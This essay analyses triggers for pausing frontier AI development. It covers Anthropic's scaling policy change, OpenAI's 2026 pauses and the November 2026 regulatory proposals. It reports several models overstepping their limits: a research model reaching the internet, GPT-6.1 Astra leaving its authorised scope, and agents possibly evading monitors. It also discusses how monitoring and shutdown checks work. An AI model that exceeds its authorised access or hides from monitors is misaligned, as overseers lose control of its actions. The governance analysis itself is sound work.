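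In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Hui Chen and colleagues build a mathematical model in which a circuit breaker makes prices more volatile and so makes a halt more likely. The Chinese case doesn't isolate this effect, because investors were also worried about a weak economy and a falling currency, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. On 26 January, with no circuit breaker in place, the index fell by about 6 percent. The rule probably made the earlier falls faster, but it wasn't the reason investors wanted to sell.

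The gap between the thresholds may also have mattered. American exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes when the market falls 7 percent, do so again at 13 percent, and close at 20 percent. In March 2020 the market reached the first threshold on four days and never reached the second.

AI developers could react to a known trigger in the same way. Suppose a government announces that developers may not publish the weights of models above a certain capability after 1 July. A company that planned to run more tests and publish in September now has a reason to skip the tests and publish in June. Nobody could then recall the copies. A rule that halts all training as soon as any company reaches a threshold would also encourage every company to get as far as possible before the halt.

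A company that sets a trigger for itself has less of this problem, because it has no regulator to get ahead of. A regulator can reduce the problem by applying the rule to existing models too, so that hurrying gains nothing. It can also avoid large sudden changes, as in Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit, where the cap moves in steps. Keeping the threshold secret would also prevent a rush, but outsiders could not tell whether anyone was enforcing it.

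### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It assigned models to AI Safety Levels by how dangerous their capabilities were, and listed the safeguards each level required. The company would pause if it became able to build more capable models before it had the safeguards for them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted comparable policies within a year.

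The policy affected at least one release. In May 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with third-level safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. Eight days earlier, however, it had narrowed that level's security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. The 2024 version of the policy also let Anthropic lower its standards if a competitor passed the same threshold without equivalent safeguards.

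On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with one that no longer promised to pause whenever safeguards fell short. According to Time, the company would now delay development only if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Instead, it promised to publish regular reports on risk and a roadmap of safety goals.

Anthropic gave several reasons. If one developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, which might make the world less safe. Tests had turned out too imprecise to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. The highest levels also required security that a company probably could not achieve without government help, and governments had done little. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that the company would not help anyone by stopping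 training while competitors raced ahead.

The first reason is consistent with the pause game, in which pausing alone made sense only if the probability of catastrophe was above 70 percent. Roger Dearnaley made a similar argument later in the year in a comment on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). He supposed that AI has an 80 percent chance of going well if a careful company builds it quickly, but only a 60 percent chance if somebody else builds it. Under those assumptions, a careful company that stops alone lowers the chance that AI goes well.

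This leaves out the chance that others follow. If everyone slowing down would raise the odds to 90 percent, a lone pause would be worthwhile when it had more than a two-thirds chance of persuading the others to slow down. That is a high threshold, but the argument also depends on the company being right that it is the careful one.

The imprecision of the tests is a weaker reason, because a company that cannot tell whether its model has crossed a dangerous threshold could set the threshold lower or improve the tests. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Time that the change showed how far methods for assessing risk had fallen behind capabilities. He worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm.

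Competition was also foreseeable, since Anthropic already had rivals in 2023, when it made the promise and benefited from making it. Amodei believes that good practices spread because recruits tell other companies why they chose Anthropic. If so, abandoning a practice can spread too, since a rival facing a costly pause can now point out that Anthropic dropped its promise. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that Anthropic draws other companies into a faster race by trying to stay in front. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field, and that good practices also spread from a company that is behind, though less powerfully.

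In November Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is a commitment, but it depends entirely on what the company's leaders believe, and it includes no test that outsiders could use to tell when Anthropic should stop.

### Building the power to intervene first

Unlike companies, governments often lack the means to act on a trigger even if they have one. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares them to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello.

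Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, propose that governments build the capacity to intervene before deciding whether to use it. They think that strict rules now could lock in mistakes or drive development abroad, while leaving everything to the market would neglect risks that companies do not bear. Their alternative rests on five assumptions:

1. Transformative AI may well arrive within about ten years.
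2. Its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, especially if governments manage it sensibly.
3. Nobody knows when or how it will arrive, or how best to govern it.
4. It will eventually need some regulation because of its importance to national security.
5. Competent institutions take a long time to build.

They derive a list of measures from these. Companies would report on their frontier models, employees could disclose dangers without fear of retaliation, and allied governments would share information. Agencies could update legal definitions without a new statute, test models before release, and set security standards for model weights. Several of these are process rules like those Casper and colleagues recommend, but Winter and Bullock place more emphasis on the government's own expertise and legal powers.

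The running example shows why this might appeal to people who disagree about the danger. Suppose an intervention after next month's test would avert 40 percent of the loss without preparation and 60 percent with it.

| Probability of harm | Lowest expected loss without preparation | Lowest expected loss with preparation | Value of preparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.4 (wait for the test) | 2.4 (wait for the test) | 1 |
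| 20% | 12 (act now) | 9.6 (wait for the test) | 2.4 |
| 50% | 18 (act now) | 18 (act now) | 0 |

Preparation helps both the optimist at 5 percent and the more worried person at 20 percent. It helps somebody at 50 percent, who would act now with or without it, only if it also makes acting now more effective. Winter and Bullock's claim that optimists and pessimists should agree on building capacity therefore applies better to mild pessimists than to people who already want a halt.

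Winter and Bullock say the burden on companies would be negligible. That is plausible for whistleblower protection, but their list also includes mandatory government testing, which could delay a release. They also argue that the stakes are so high that almost any measure that improves the odds even slightly is justified. This argument is too broad, because it would support a precautionary halt as easily as preparation.

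An agency with expert staff, good information and broad powers can still put off a decision for the same reasons a company does. Radical optionality makes it possible to act on a trigger, but someone has to choose the trigger. If officials had stockpiled swine flu vaccine in 1976, they would still have needed a rule for how many new outbreaks would start the vaccinations.

### What companies did in 2026

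AI companies made four large decisions to stop or delay work in the second half of 2026. Only one followed closely from a threshold the company had published in advance.

| Decision | Evidence | Action | Cost | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The July attack on Hugging Face, and signs that Astra had critical cyber capabilities | Two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release, with the largest planned run on hold | Delays to research, and computing power for monitoring | Better isolation and monitoring, and more evidence of alignment for the largest run |
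| OpenAI, September | A research model gained limited internet access | Pause in training, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models | 11 days | Security tests, repairs, and better monitoring and shutdown systems |
| OpenAI, late September | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | Shelved the public release planned for October | The planned release | None reported |
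| Anthropic, autumn | No incident, but a decision to require higher standards | Delayed pretraining of the next model from November to January | At least six weeks, partly offset by smaller research | Anthropic's own satisfaction with its progress |

#### OpenAI's August pause

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy, calls for safeguards during development as well as before release for models that reach its "Critical" level of cyber capabilities. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says it determined on 7 August that its unreleased model Astra might have reached this level. The company acted on preliminary evidence without waiting for proof.

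OpenAI stopped only some of its work. Immediately after the attack on Hugging Face, it paused runs of frontier models that could execute code or reach the internet, then examined each kind of work separately to decide whether it could resume. It moved safety and alignment research to the more secure systems first, which partly answers the worry that a pause also halts the research that would make it worthwhile. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's largest planned training runs were still on hold when it announced the measures on 18 August. OpenAI restarted the largest one on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*.

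OpenAI described the cost as great without giving a total, but estimated that the new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the model usage it monitors. Paused work could resume once it met specific security requirements, but the largest run needed "more evidence of alignment", and OpenAI did not say how much.

According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was also rewriting the framework as its models approached the thresholds. Anthropic had rewritten its policy at a similar point. Outsiders cannot rely on a threshold that may change as soon as a model reaches it, although a rewrite can make rules stricter, and OpenAI said it wanted to go beyond the existing framework.

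The most precise trigger OpenAI announced that month concerns alarms during training and testing. If the monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If the teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

This rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. That is reasonable because pausing one run for a few hours does little harm, so even a fairly low probability of danger justifies it. The rule also keeps arguments about ambiguous evidence from delaying a pause. Its main weakness is that the response can be slow. OpenAI aims to send the alarm within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting a problem, so an hour could pass before anyone stops the run. Serious losses can happen faster than that, as when Knight Capital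 lost $460 million in 45 minutes.

#### The September pause

OpenAI paused again the following month after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as writing that it resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which means the pause began on 20 September. The Press Trust of India had earlier given the same date for the incident. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, which appears to be an error.

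The two pauses show how hard it is to choose a condition for restarting. In August OpenAI strengthened its research systems, tested them and resumed work, but within weeks a model got past a boundary again. The evidence that satisfied the company in August was therefore incomplete. However, OpenAI says it contained the September incident, and it stopped more of its work than it had in August.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes what the company did before restarting. OpenAI built offline training environments, had its strongest models attack them, and repaired the weaknesses they found. It reported that the attackers found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which is a weaker finding than no route at all. The company did not publish in advance what result would have kept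 the pause going.

Two outside safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reported on 22 October that their pilot review earlier in the year had also uncovered several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes. Their review is therefore independent evidence that the weaknesses existed but not that they were fixed, and OpenAI itself decided that it was safe to resume training.

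#### The cancelled release

GPT-6.1 Astra was an easier case because OpenAI shelved it before release. Customers lost a possible improvement but kept the model they were using. When OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o in 2025, it had to replace a model that hundreds of millions of people had already received. The evidence about Astra was also more direct than in August, since OpenAI's own tests showed that it did not reliably stay within the limits it had been given.

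It is less clear whether OpenAI had cancelled the model or postponed it. Vanguard's headline reported a cancellation, while CBS News wrote that the company was holding off. This matters because a postponement needs a condition for release. Without one, commercial pressure can determine when the company judges the model good enough.

#### Anthropic's delay without an incident

Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Amodei wrote that the company had decided to require better security and alignment first, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Dozens of engineers moved from capabilities work to safety and security, and more than 100 others were to follow, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with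 progress on security by January.

Acting before anything goes wrong is better for security, because later improvements cannot retrieve a model's weights once a rival has stolen them. Acting early also lets the company avoid setting its standards in the middle of a crisis. But outsiders then have no event by which to judge whether six weeks was too long or too short.

The delay may have little effect on AI progress, because pretraining is only one part of development and Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland reports a median estimate from the AI Futures Project's model that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The delay may still be worthwhile because it gives Anthropic time to improve security, which protects the model however soon it arrives.

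Nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the company is the only source for both the original date and the new one. Some readers on LessWrong wondered whether Anthropic was calling a normal gap between training runs a pause. But Anthropic had already told investors in its 26 October IPO filing that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining by more than a month, and a company takes a legal risk if it misleads investors in such a filing.

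The same article argues that the delay probably did Anthropic little harm. The company released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, and its shares rose by about 7 percent on the day the delay made headlines. The rise is poor evidence, because index funds had to buy the shares that day. Still, a company will find it easier to keep a commitment to postpone a future model than one to withdraw a product people are paying for.

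Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. They could confirm basic facts, such as when pretraining starts and how many engineers have changed teams. They would find it harder to judge whether the security is good enough, unless Anthropic writes down what "good enough" means before January.

### The November proposals as triggers

On 30 November 2026 Amodei published proposals for a law on frontier AI. Within hours, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, published proposals for common standards. All three accept that companies should sometimes stop, but their proposals differ in how specific they are about when companies should stop and who would make them do so.

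#### Amodei's law

Amodei proposes that companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. He wants the government to follow a well-defined procedure, so that officials do not make arbitrary decisions in secret.

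Lifland supports this power but thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable, because nobody can yet measure the risks well. The threshold of "unacceptable risk" is not defined numerically. A procedure can settle who decides and how a company may appeal, but it cannot make the evidence clearer.

The 60-to-90-day waiting period has a better trigger. It would start whenever a company finished a model with significantly greater capabilities, whether or not anybody had found a danger, so nobody would have to argue about evidence before it began. It would also end automatically unless an agency extended it, which makes it unlikely to become a permanent halt.

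Its weak point is the word "significantly", because a company could release a series of small improvements, none large enough to start the wait. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, even if every improvement counted, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if it stayed in force throughout. These estimates are medians of very wide ranges. They are much lower than the 12 to 18 months in Häggström's example, which assumed that companies made no progress during each wait.

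Common Dreams (2026) reports that Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI considers the waiting periods too short to prevent a dramatic acceleration. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar goes much further. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. Anyone could check whether those rules were in place, but that condition depends on what Congress does, not on whether AI has become safer.

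Amodei considers two ways a law could control the overall pace of AI development. It could limit the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable, or forbid them to train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He prefers the second. Two AI Futures Project researchers, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, think it would fail because nobody can reliably judge how dangerous a future model will be. Companies might then continue much as before, but with official approval.

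A cap on computing power is easier to measure than a capability threshold, but the threshold is closer to the danger people care about. A regulator could combine them by making the cap the default and raising it only when a company provides good evidence of safety. Disputed evidence would delay further progress instead of the restriction, as in OpenAI's 30-minute rule.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic would support such a law. Bullock, who co-wrote *Radical Optionality*, agrees with much of the essay but says the only federal bill Anthropic has backed would have restricted the government's ability to block dangerous models. He proposes that someone write the strong bill Amodei describes and see whether the company supports it. Amodei has promised that one of his priorities will be getting as many of his principles as possible passed into law.

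#### Altman and Brockman's limits

In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman propose limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding. The limits would rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. At each capability threshold, a developer would have to show it had sufficient safeguards before going further.

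Their main measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability *p*ᵢ to each successive piece of a text with *N* pieces, its perplexity is

exp[−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ].

A model that gave every piece a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Lower perplexity is better. OpenAI has promised to publish its figures, and Amodei has welcomed this as a step towards a common measure.

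But perplexity depends on how a model divides up the text. Suppose one company's model splits a passage into 1,300 pieces and has a perplexity of 8. Another model that assigns the whole passage the same probability, but splits it into 1,000 pieces, has a perplexity of about 15. Companies could correct for this by measuring per character, but they would still have to agree on which text to use. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity does not capture improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without reaching the next threshold, as has already happened with legal limits based on training computing power.

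Altman and Brockman suggest that the first threshold should focus on monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing. To turn this into a usable trigger, a company could plant examples of misbehaviour among a model's tasks and measure the share its monitors catch. The required share should rise with the probability of harm, as it did for watchful waiting. The planted examples would have to be realistic enough that the model did not recognise them as tests.

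The proposal mostly lacks the other parts. It does not specify where the first limit lies, who would check that a company had stopped there, or what would happen to a company that continued. OpenAI complains that it made costly safety decisions, including the September pause, without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards, and it still would not know under a standard that nobody verifies. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman described the proposal as a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot.
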